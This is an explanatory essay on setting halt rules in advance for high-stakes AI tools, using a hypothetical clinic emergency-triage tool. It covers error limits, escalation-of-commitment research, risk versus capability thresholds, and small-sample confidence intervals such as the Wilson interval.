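# Halt rules fixed in advance for high-stakes AI tools: error limits, small-sample statistics and public commitments

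## What a halt rule contains and why it is fixed in advance

A halt rule is a condition, written before the results are known, under which the development, release or use of a tool must stop. Medicine has long used such rules in clinical trials and in the oversight of devices, and anyone developing an artificial intelligence (AI) tool whose mistakes can injure people can use them too. The developer writes down what error rate would be too high and how strong the evidence of it must be.

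In a hypothetical example, a clinic wants software that flags patient messages describing an emergency, so that a nurse phones the patient at once. If the tool misses a message about chest pain, the patient may wait until morning. The developer will accept a tool that misses at most 5% of emergencies, and the first test set contains 50 real emergencies.

A sentence such as "we aim to overlook fewer than 2% of emergencies by spring" is a performance target. If the team misses it, they work harder while the tool stays in use. An alarm is closer to a halt rule because it also has a threshold. When the weekly count of overlooked emergencies passes some number, an engineer gets a message and investigates. But the engineer may conclude that all is well, and the alarm doesn't require anyone to stop using the tool. An off switch is the technical means of disabling the tool. A clinic needs a halt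 rule to settle when to use the switch. It also needs a working switch, or it may find on the day that nobody knows how to route the messages back to the nurses.

### Error rates, samples and intervals

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of real emergencies that the tool fails to flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. The two rates have different denominators, so missing three of 50 emergencies gives a miss rate of 6%, however many harmless messages the tool sorted correctly. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. A tool that flags every message has a miss rate of zero but is useless, because the nurses still have to read every message.

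The 50 emergencies are a sample of all the emergencies the tool will ever be used on. The true rate is the share of all those emergencies that the tool would miss. Nobody can test the tool on every one, so the developer sees only the miss rate in the sample. With 50 cases, that rate can differ a good deal from the true rate by chance.

Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 5%. A test on 50 emergencies then produces two and a half misses on average, but there is about an 8% chance of no misses at all, and about a 10% chance of five or more, which would look like a miss rate of 10% or worse. Now suppose the true rate is 10%, twice the limit. That tool still has about an 11% chance of two misses or fewer, and so of a score that looks safe. (These figures assume that one miss does not make another more likely.)

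A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. With three misses in 50, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from a lower bound of about 2% to an upper bound of about 16%. The "95%" describes the method. If the developer repeated the test many times on fresh emergencies and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true rate. The 5% limit lies well inside the interval, so the result is compatible with a tool comfortably within the limit and with one that misses emergencies at three times the tolerated rate.

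### The parts of the rule

A halt rule that people can apply without a quarrel has eight parts. In the example a developer might fill them in like this:

| Part | Entry for the message-reading tool |
|---|---|
| The error counted | An emergency that the tool fails to flag |
| The cases | 50 messages that physicians judged to be emergencies without seeing the tool's output |
| The limit | A miss rate of 5% |
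| The strength of evidence | The end of the 95% confidence interval that the developer will compare with the limit |
| The schedule of looks | One analysis, after the tool has processed all 50 messages |
| The action | The clinic does not switch the tool on, and nurses go on reading every message |
| The person who decides | The clinic's medical director, who had no part in building or choosing the tool |
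| The restart condition | A result on fresh emergencies that satisfies the same limit |

Omitting even one of these items can make a halt rule ambiguous, though most of them look like formalities. Suppose the developer has written only "we will stop if the miss rate is above 5%", and the test produces three misses, a rate of 6%. A cautious reader would conclude that the developer should stop. Another could object that the uncertainty interval extends down to 2%, so the test hasn't shown that the true rate is above 5%. Both readings fit the rule because it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

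The schedule causes similar trouble. If somebody checks after the first 20 messages and finds two misses, the rate so far is 10%, and a colleague may reasonably want to wait for the other 30. Vague wording about the action can be worse than either. "Pause" might mean that the clinic turns the tool off tonight, or that the developer postpones the next version while existing customers all keep using the current one. Finally, the restart condition keeps a halt from ending merely because people are tired of it.

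### Why the developer writes it first

One reason to write the rule early is that people tend to persist with a course of action they have chosen even as the results get worse. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. It is related to the sunk cost effect, which *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes as the influence of earlier, unrecoverable investments on a decision.

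In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a financial officer at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get 10 million dollars. Others were told that a different officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further while the other did the opposite, and divided another 20 million dollars between the two. Staw measured commitment as the amount students gave to the division funded earlier. They gave it more if they had made the first choice themselves, and more if its results were bad. Bad results from a student's own choice raised commitment further still. Each of the two main effects was about half a standard deviation, a respectable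 size for an experiment of this kind.

This finding has held up only in part. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 online participants, the same materials and a preregistered analysis plan. People again gave more to a division they had picked themselves. But this time bad results made people give less, and the extra effect of combining responsibility with bad results did not appear. After bad news, participants who had made the first choice gave the failing division an average of 8.4 million dollars, against 7.0 million from those who had inherited it. That comparison is the closest to a developer with a disappointing test. The difference is in the direction Staw would predict, but Dhanda and colleagues do not list it among their significant pairwise differences.

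Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found that it made no detectable difference who had taken the first decision. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants put more money into whichever division was doing well. The replication left out one step of the original, in which the students who made the first choice also had to justify it in writing. If self-justification drives the effect, that step could matter, and the replication is a weaker test than its sample size suggests. In older attempts that Białek and colleagues list, the effect appeared in simulated managerial decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry for Staw's paper in an online atlas of replications, lists one mixed outcome and one failure, and does not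 include the 2025 replication. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard protocols of experimental economics and found that people did respond differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment.

There is decent but uneven evidence that people tend to favour a project because they chose it, but little evidence for the stronger claim that bad news makes them double down. The experiments use imaginary companies, and none involves a team that has spent two years on a medical product.

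Outsiders may add to the pressure to continue. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), *Staying the course*, found that observers saw decision makers who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. A manager who halts a project may therefore lose trust, even when halting is right. A rule written in advance might reduce this risk, since the manager who halts is then keeping a promise, but this is a guess that the experiments did not test.

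The second reason for writing the rule early is that anyone who picks the limit after seeing the score can pick one that the score satisfies. If the tool misses four of the 50 emergencies, a rate of 8%, a team that has not committed to a limit can argue that 10% was always the realistic standard for a first version. Or it can reread the four messages and decide that two were ambiguous and never belonged in the test, which leaves two misses in 48, or 4.2%, and the tool passes. Either decision may be sincere, and might even be correct, but the team makes it only because the tool failed. It does not recheck the messages that the tool got right, some of which may be just as ambiguous.

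Leaving the limit open until the results are in also invalidates the statistics. Any calculation of how often a bad tool would pass the test assumes that the developer would have applied the same limit to the same cases whatever the outcome. If the developer would have switched to another limit after a failure, a bad tool passes more often than the calculation implies, and no one can work out how much more often. Before the test, no one knows which limit would suit the project, so people can argue about 3%, 5% or 10% on the merits, by asking what an overlooked emergency does to a patient and how the nurses perform without the tool.

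The evidence is mixed on whether setting a limit in advance changes what people do. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of loosening people's attachment to losing projects. Setting minimum targets, and changing policy if the project missed them, was among the three that worked best. Fréry (2022) recommends that managers set a similar limit, a "maximum acceptable loss". But later research on new-product launches found little benefit when managers committed to a stopping rule they had designed themselves. It also found that managers distorted the information they received so that a failing launch looked healthier than it was. This suggests that a private resolution is not enough, and it gives a developer good reason to define the error and the cases so tightly that little is left to interpret, and to have somebody else apply the rule.

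### What a fixed rule cannot foresee

The main objection to fixing a rule in advance is that people learn things after they write it. Suppose the tool overlooks nine of the 50 emergencies and the rule calls for a halt. Then an engineer discovers that a fault in the test software cut off the second half of every long message, and that all nine were long. The result now reflects the faulty test more than the tool. Or suppose the rule calls for a halt when the tool is already in use and half the nurses are out sick, so that without the tool the messages would sit unread for a day. A halt might then injure more patients than it protects. It is at least as worrying that the rule may let a dangerous tool keep running. The tool may stay within its overall limit while overlooking nearly every emergency that patients describe in Spanish, because the test set contained hardly any such messages.

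The Spanish messages are the easier problem, because a halt rule sets the conditions under which people must stop but need not prevent them from stopping for other good reasons. The developer can say so in the rule.

When the rule calls for a halt that someone thinks is a mistake, the usual solution is to have written an exception into the rule. The developer names in advance who may override a halt and on what grounds, such as a proven fault in the test. Before the tool goes back into use, that person records the test result, the new information and the reasons for the override, and sets a date when the override ends. In the example, the medical director could let the tool continue after reading the engineer's findings, and would sign a page explaining why, with a repeat of the test due within two weeks. The developer may also adopt a better limit, as long as it applies from the next test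 and the last result stands.

This reply concedes that a rule with an override is no longer strictly binding, and a sufficiently motivated person can find new information after any bad result. Much therefore depends on who holds the override. Dunegan and colleagues tested, inside a working organisation, the advice that somebody other than the original decision maker should make the later decisions, and found conditional support for it as a way of reducing escalation. The result is modest, but it favours the medical director over the head of the project. The written record also helps. Without a rule, a team can carry on after a bad test without deciding anything. The rule requires somebody to sign, so if the same director signs three times in a year because of a "faulty test", a colleague can compare the three records.

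## Choosing which errors count and where to set the limit

### From injuries to a miss rate

The clinic needs to justify its 5% limit, preferably by estimating how many people the tool might hurt. Suppose patients send the clinic 10,000 messages a year and 2% of them, or 200, describe an emergency. A tool that misses 5% of these emergencies misses ten a year. Most of those ten patients will be fine because they also call an ambulance, the trouble passes, or a nurse reads the message in time the next morning. If one miss in ten leads to an injury that a prompt phone call would have prevented, the clinic should expect about one such injury a year.

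A developer can run the same sum backwards, starting from the number of injuries the clinic is prepared to tolerate:

limit = tolerated injuries per year ÷ (emergencies per year × chance that a miss causes an injury)

With one tolerated injury, 200 emergencies and a chance of one in ten, the limit is 1 ÷ (200 × 0.1), or 5%.

The clinic can count its messages, and physicians can judge which ones are emergencies. The chance that a missed emergency causes an injury is much harder to estimate. The limit drops to 2% if one miss in four causes an injury and rises to 10% if one in 20 does. Physicians could review old messages that got late replies and find out what happened to the patients, but 20 or 30 such cases would give only a rough figure. With so little evidence, it seems wiser to use the highest chance the physicians find believable and accept a limit that may be stricter than necessary.

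The developer also has to decide what counts as an error. "Emergency" could cover both a heart attack and a broken finger. If the physicians count only threats to life, there are fewer emergencies, but each miss is more likely to do harm. False alarms can injure people too, by keeping a nurse on the phone while a real emergency waits. If the developer expects half of the tolerated harm to come from such delays, misses can cause only half an injury a year, and the limit becomes 2.5%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a real case of dividing a limit among dangers. US rules for rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same.

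Total harm also depends on how many clinics use the tool. If the developer sells it to 100 similar clinics, the same 5% means about 100 injuries a year, even though each patient's risk is unchanged. A bad update could also silence the tool in all 100 clinics on the same night. Regulators in other industries often set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for single events that kill many people.

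### Misses against false alarms

A tool of this kind usually gives each message a score and flags those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more emergencies and also flags more harmless messages. With invented figures for the clinic's 200 emergencies and 9,800 harmless messages, the trade might look like this:

| Cut-off | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flags everything) | 0 (0%) | 9,800 (100%) |
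| 0.1 | 4 (2%) | 2,940 (30%) |
| 0.3 | 10 (5%) | 980 (10%) |
| 0.6 | 30 (15%) | 196 (2%) |
| 1 (flags nothing) | 200 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

The rule needs separate limits on misses and false alarms. If it limited only misses, the useless tool in the top row would pass, and if it limited only false alarms, the silent one in the bottom row would. A limit on overall accuracy wouldn't solve this, since the silent tool sorts 98% of messages correctly. The rule also needs to name the cut-off. Otherwise, a developer whose tool fails on misses can lower the cut-off and report only the drop in misses.

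At a cut-off of 0.1, only about one flagged message in 16 is a real emergency. Nurses who phone 15 healthy people for each sick one may start to put off the calls, and the false alarms then lead to missed emergencies that no test of the software will show. The harm from false alarms is easier to see in breast cancer screening. *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of people who have ten screenings are called back at least once because of a false alarm, and that over 20% undergo an unnecessary biopsy. It puts the cost in the United States at about 2.8 billion dollars a year.

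Mammography also provides an example of deriving a cut-off from data. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked how many screening mammograms software could "rule out", so that no radiologist would need to read them. They used 114,229 mammograms from a single institution, of which 864 showed a cancer that doctors confirmed within 12 months. An open-source model called Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score. The researchers then simulated leaving unread all images at or below a given score.

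The researchers compared two cut-offs. The first, 0.20, maximises a statistic called Youden's J, which equals one minus the miss rate minus the false alarm rate. It would spare radiologists 75% of their reading but leave 223 cancers unread. Radiologists had already missed 82 of those, so the change would add 141 missed cancers. But radiologists with fewer images to read might do better on the rest. If they caught 30% of the 66 cancers they had previously missed among the remaining images, the net increase would be 121.

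Bernstein and colleagues call this cut-off mathematically optimal, but it is optimal only by Youden's J, which treats a percentage point of misses as exactly as bad as a percentage point of false alarms. With 131 healthy cases for every cancer, that means accepting one missed cancer to avoid 131 unnecessary readings. In the clinic, the same formula would treat one overlooked emergency as exactly as bad as 49 wasted phone calls. Somebody might defend those ratios, but people can use the formula without having to defend them.

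The second cut-off starts from harm. It is the highest score at which the total number of missed cancers does not rise, and if radiologists catch 30% of what they used to miss, it comes out at 0.05. The trouble is that the 30% is hypothetical. The counts that Bernstein and colleagues publish for each cut-off show how much depends on it:

| Cut-off | Reading saved | Cancers ruled out | Of these, caught by radiologists before | Net change in missed cancers if radiologists catch 10% / 30% / 70% of those they used to miss |
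|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 17 | 11 | −3 / −32 / −88 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | +17 / −9 / −60 |
| 0.09 | 53% | 109 | 65 | +55 / +34 / −8 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | +134 / +121 / +95 |

The safe cut-off saves either a fifth of the reading or more than half, depending on the assumption. Bernstein and colleagues propose an experiment with radiologists to measure the missing number, and they recommend neither cut-off for clinical use. Their data are retrospective and come from one site, and the radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional images that the model could not use. The method is still a good one to copy because it ties the cut-off to a harm that people can argue about and identifies the number they still have to find out.

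The study also shows why a rule must specify the denominator of its error rate. At a cut-off of 0.20, the model misses 223 of 864 cancers, a miss rate of 26%. Bernstein and colleagues mostly report the share of ruled-out mammograms that contain a cancer, which is 223 of 85,220, or 0.26%. Both figures are correct, so the same tool would pass or fail a limit of "an error rate below 1%" depending on which one the developer picked. Writing the counts next to the rates makes mistakes easier to catch. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Triage with AI*, gives one rate as 0.017% where the published paper has 0.17%, and anyone who divides the 141 cancers by the number of ruled-out mammograms can spot the error.

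### Absolute limits, human comparators and grave events

The clinic's limit of one injury a year is absolute, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone else performs. Medical device regulators also use fixed benchmarks, called performance goals. An absolute limit lets a developer compare the tool with other dangers. Suppose one miss in 100 is fatal and the clinic has 5,000 patients. Ten misses a year then mean one death every ten years, or a yearly risk of about one in 50,000 for each patient. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The tool falls between these limits, where a principle that began in British workplace law requires operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The clinic could do the same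 by halting the tool above 5% and requiring improvements between, say, 1% and 5% unless they fail that cost test.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied these official numbers from another industry or country. Some looked at the risks that people accept when they drive, and few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

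A developer can instead compare the tool with the people it replaces, since halting the tool usually means going back to them. If the nurses overlook 8% of emergencies when reading the messages themselves, halting a tool that overlooks 6% will probably injure more patients. An absolute limit doesn't account for this difference. The radiologists in the mammography study missed 148 of the 864 cancers, or 17%, so a 5% limit would have shut down ordinary human screening. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by the French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones.

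For a fair comparison, the nurses have to read the same 50 emergencies as the tool, under ordinary working conditions, and their score is then just as uncertain as the tool's. The developer must also keep the baseline fixed. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that AI companies compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models, and warn that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline moves. If each version of the message reader is allowed an error rate one percentage point higher than the last, five new versions can raise the rate from 5% to 10% and all pass.

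Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as a yardstick. They argue that AI systems fail in ways that differ from human failures and are hard to predict, so engineers should judge them as they judge other safety-critical technology. The mammography data partly support this. Of the 223 cancers that Mirai would have ruled out at a cut-off of 0.20, the radiologists had caught 141, so the model and the radiologists were largely missing different patients. Even if both missed the same number, the model would miss some cancers that a radiologist would have caught. But the clinic still has to handle tonight's messages, and it can't choose sensibly how to do so without knowing how the nurses perform. The difference in failures seems to be a reason to add an absolute ceiling and to look at which cases the tool misses, but it isn't a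 good reason to ignore the comparison.

Some events are so grave that it makes no sense to wait for an error rate. Ziosi and colleagues cite a goal from safety engineering that no single failure shall cause loss of life. A clinic could write that one death following a miss halts the tool, whatever its error rate. By the figures above, a tool exactly at the limit would cause at least one death in about 10% of years, and two or more in about 0.5%. So a one-death rule will occasionally halt a tool that is within its limit, which may be acceptable if the halt lasts a week and the clinic learns what went wrong. But across 100 clinics, the same tool would cause about ten deaths a year, and a rule that halted it everywhere after one death would do so within weeks. Either the number of deaths that triggers a halt has to grow with the number of patients, or the halt has to apply only to the clinic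 where the death happened.

### Limits for subgroups

Suppose 180 of the 200 yearly emergencies arrive in English and 20 in Spanish. A tool that misses five in each language has an overall miss rate of 5%, but the rate is under 3% for English speakers and 25% for Spanish speakers. The natural remedy is a separate limit for each language.

But every split leaves fewer cases for each estimate. A test set of 50 emergencies with the same mix contains five in Spanish. A tool that misses a quarter of Spanish emergencies still has about a 24% chance of catching all five, and a single miss gives a very imprecise estimate of 20%. Collecting 50 Spanish emergencies at this clinic would take two and a half years.

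Using more groups also makes it more likely that one of them will reach the halt limit by chance. If the developer divides the 50 emergencies into five groups of ten and halts the tool when any group has two or more misses, a tool with a true miss rate of 5% in every group has about a 36% chance of being halted.

Dropping the subgroup limits wouldn't solve this, because then nobody would find the Spanish problem either. It helps to choose, before the test, the one or two groups for whom the tool is most likely to fail or a miss would do the most harm, and to collect extra cases from them, from other clinics if necessary. Sometimes the limit for such a group should be stricter than the overall one. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet tighter risk limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. But a strict limit on a small group is also the hardest kind to test. Even with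 864 cancers, Bernstein and colleagues list the lack of separate results by age or breast density as a limitation of their study.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

"One injury a year" and "a 5% miss rate" are different kinds of limit, even though the clinic calculated one from the other. The first limits harm in the world, and the second limits the tool's errors in a test. Koessler and colleagues draw the same distinction for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that requires the company to add safeguards or stop. Frontier developers worry that a model can do too much, but the same reasoning applies to the clinic's concern that its tool can do too little.

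Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because such thresholds refer directly to what people care about, let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, and make it harder to decide, once the risk has been estimated, that it was acceptable all along. But estimating the risk is extremely hard for frontier AI. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare by nature, and nobody understands well why the models fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. A company also has a motive to produce a low estimate if the estimate decides whether it may release the model.

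Koessler and colleagues advise setting the risk threshold first, then tracing the steps by which an ability could lead to harm. The company sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where those steps would push the risk over the risk threshold. For now, they think the company should base its decisions mainly on the capability threshold. A risk estimate above the risk threshold might require the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, but it wouldn't determine the decision by itself. If risk estimates become more reliable, they would give them more weight.

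The clinic can follow the same plan. Whether the tool runs depends on the miss rate, because the developer can measure it. The injury calculation stays on file as the reason for the limit. If the physicians later learn that one miss in four causes an injury, the developer will know to set the limit for the next test at 2%.

### Are AI developers' limits too lax?

Khlaaf and West, who write mainly about military uses of AI, criticize how the industry sets its limits more harshly. In their account, engineers estimated the risks of nuclear power and other dangerous technologies, and elected bodies and regulators decided through public deliberation how much risk was tolerable. They argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs, replaced measurable limits with vague claims about capabilities, and used an arms race with China to justify lower standards.

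One table in their paper lists the four bands, called safety integrity levels, that safety engineers use to sort protective systems by how often they fail when needed. Systems in the strictest band fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the time, and those in the weakest between 1% and 10%. A miss rate of 5% falls in the weakest band, which is an uncomfortable comparison for the clinic.

The band a system needs, and so whether 5% is too lax, depends on how dangerous the situation is without the system and on what other protection exists. A tool that only moves urgent messages to the top of the pile, while nurses read the whole pile by morning, can be allowed more misses than one whose rejected messages nobody reads. To show convincingly that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need roughly 3,000 emergencies without a single miss, or 15 years of the clinic's messages. A developer who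 can't show this can still offer the tool, but shouldn't tell the clinic to stop reading the messages it doesn't flag.

The charge that frontier AI companies are lax is hard to test because they haven't stated limits that anyone could compare. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. None of the 12 stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or documented how it had set that tolerance. xAI specified a severity of more than 100 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither company gave a probability to compare with the aviation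 standard, under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours.

The difficulty of estimating risk explains some of this, since nobody can honestly put a figure like one in a billion on a kind of disaster that has never happened. But the companies also left out how they chose their tolerances, which they could have explained without any forecasting. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts to get around them that may succeed, although a company can count such attempts in a test. Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, and some companies may do better in private than on paper. On this evidence, Khlaaf and West haven't shown that the limits are laxer than aviation's or nuclear power's. The evidence better supports their claim that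 the companies decide for themselves what is tolerable, in terms that outsiders can't check. Koessler and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to capability thresholds, also think that regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk.

When the risk is hard to estimate, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) would place the burden of uncertainty on the manufacturer, who should demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, instead of leaving others to investigate after an accident. The developer of a message reader can do this much more easily than the developer of a frontier model, because emergencies are common enough to count and physicians can say which ones the tool missed. Only the chance that a miss injures someone remains mostly guesswork, and the clinic's patients have as good a claim as the developer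 to say how cautious that guess should be.

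## Measuring an error rate on a small test set: the Wilson interval

The clinic's halt rule compares the 5% limit with one end of a confidence interval. There are many ways to compute that interval, and with thousands of cases the choice hardly matters. But with 50 cases and no misses, one respectable method puts the whole interval below 5%, while another extends it to 8.5%. So the developer has to choose the method before the test, like the rest of the rule.

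### How the textbook interval fails

Most introductory courses teach the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n )

Here n is the number of emergencies and p̂ is the miss rate in the sample. The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far a sample's miss rate typically lies from the true rate. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. By the central limit theorem, sample averages follow this curve more closely as the sample grows.

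With three misses in 50, p̂ is 6% and the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%. A negative miss rate is impossible, which suggests that the bell curve fits badly here. With no misses, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies that the tool can never miss an emergency. A tool that misses 2% of emergencies still has a 36% chance of getting through 50 of them without a miss.

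Cutting off the negative part of the Wald interval doesn't fix the upper end, which is often too low. Coverage measures how often a method's intervals contain the true rate, and for 50 cases it can be calculated by adding binomial probabilities. Suppose the true miss rate is 6%, just over the limit. The tool then has a 19% chance of missing one emergency or none, and in both cases the Wald interval ends below 6%. Including the few samples whose intervals lie entirely above 6%, coverage is 81% instead of the intended 95%, and nearly all the intervals that exclude the true rate make the tool look safer than it is.

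Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval's coverage doesn't reliably improve with more data. With 100 cases, the 95% Wald interval has 95.2% coverage if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% with one more case. These jumps happen because errors come in whole numbers, so a tiny change in the true rate or the sample size can leave the true rate outside the interval for a fairly common result.

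Textbooks try to prevent poor coverage by setting conditions, such as a sample large enough to expect at least five errors and five correct results. Brown and colleagues collected such conditions from 11 popular texts and found them defective. Even as the sample grows without limit, requiring five expected errors still allows some true error rates at which coverage is no better than 87.5%. Requiring ten raises that figure to only 92.6%.

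### How the Wilson interval repairs the fault

The American statistician Edwin B. Wilson proposed a better interval in his 1927 paper *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. The interval contains every possible true rate that is consistent with the data.

If the true miss rate were p, the miss rates observed in samples of n emergencies would have a standard deviation of √( p(1 − p) ÷ n ). The score test rejects p if the observed miss rate is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from p. The Wilson interval consists of every p that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this construction "inverting" the test.

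Suppose the tool misses none of the 50. For a candidate rate of 5%, the standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points, so the observed rate of zero is 1.6 standard deviations too low, and 5% stays in. For a candidate rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 4.2 points, zero is 2.4 standard deviations too low, and 10% goes out. The end of the interval lies somewhere in between, where the distance is exactly 1.96 standard deviations. Writing z for 1.96 and squaring both sides gives

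(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

Multiplying by n and collecting the powers of p turns this into a quadratic equation:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0

Its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With no misses, p̂ is zero and the last term disappears. One solution is p = 0, and the other is

p = z² ÷ (n + z²) = 3.84 ÷ 53.84 = 7.1%

So with no misses in 50 test cases, the interval is 0% to 7.1%. With three misses, the equation is 53.84p² − 9.84p + 0.18 = 0, and its solutions, 2.1% and 16.2%, are the ends of the interval.

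Solving the quadratic once and for all gives a formula that fits in a spreadsheet. For x misses in n cases:

centre = (x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

half-width = z ÷ (n + z²) × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 )

For three misses, the centre is 4.92 ÷ 53.84, or 9.1%, and the half-width is 7.1 percentage points. The centre is higher than the observed 6% because the formula in effect adds about two misses and two successes to the sample. (Adding and subtracting the rounded figures gives 2.0% for the lower end. Unrounded ones give 2.1%.)

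The Wald interval also comes from inverting a test, which differs from Wilson's only in that it computes the standard deviation at the observed rate, p̂, whatever candidate rate it is testing. After 50 emergencies without a miss, that standard deviation is zero, so the test rejects a true rate of 2%, or even 0.01%, as infinitely far from the data. The mistake is to treat the variability estimated from the sample as the true variability. A sample without a miss shows no variability, but the next sample could still contain one.

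Wilson's test uses the variation that samples would show if the candidate rate were true. At a candidate rate of 2%, some samples would have no misses and some would have two or three, so the test doesn't reject it. The same change explains why the interval for three misses is lopsided around 6%. If the true rate were 16%, samples would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so a result of 6% would not be surprising and the interval extends far upwards. If the true rate were 2%, the standard deviation would be only 2.0 points, so the interval stops well before zero. It can't go below zero, because a single miss rules out a true rate of exactly zero.

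The Wilson interval is still an approximation. It uses a symmetric bell curve, but misses come in whole numbers, and when they are rare their distribution has a longer tail on the high side.

### Other methods for the same 50 cases

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself instead of the bell curve, so statisticians call it the exact method. Its upper end is the true miss rate at which a tool would have a 2.5% chance of missing as few cases as it did, or fewer. For three misses in 50, the upper end is 16.5%, because a tool with that true miss rate would miss three or fewer in 2.5% of tests. The lower end is the rate at which a tool would miss three or more in 2.5% of tests.

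The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate is before the test. The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The test data update this distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%, except that the lower end is set to zero if there are no misses. Unlike a confidence interval, the result has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior.

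Agresti and Coull proposed a shortcut in 1998. The developer adds about two misses and two successes to the real counts and then applies the textbook formula. The resulting interval has the same centre as Wilson's but is a little wider.

The bootstrap calculates an interval by repeated sampling instead of a formula. A program draws 50 results at random from the 50 real ones, allowing repeats, and records the miss rate. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates forms the interval. The method is popular and works well for many complicated statistics, but if the original sample contains no misses, every sample drawn from it also contains none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

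For the clinic's tool, the six methods give these intervals:

| Method | No misses in 50 | Three misses in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 12.6% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 14% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 4.9% | 1.7% to 15.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| Agresti-Coull | −1.4% to 8.5% | 1.4% to 16.8% |

With three misses, the last four methods in the table give similar intervals. With no misses, a developer using the Jeffreys interval could announce that the whole range is under the 5% limit, but one using any of the three methods below it could not. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they find these two and Agresti-Coull very similar and suggest Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest. This is sensible general advice for estimating proportions, but a halt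 rule is most likely to be close to its threshold when misses are rare, and Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull then differ too much for a developer to choose among them after seeing the score.

### Coverage and width

The next table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals at three true miss rates, for tests on 50 emergencies. The figures are calculated from the binomial distribution, not simulated.

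| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 64% | 92% | 81% |
| Jeffreys | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| Wilson | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| Agresti-Coull | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98% | 99% | 99% |

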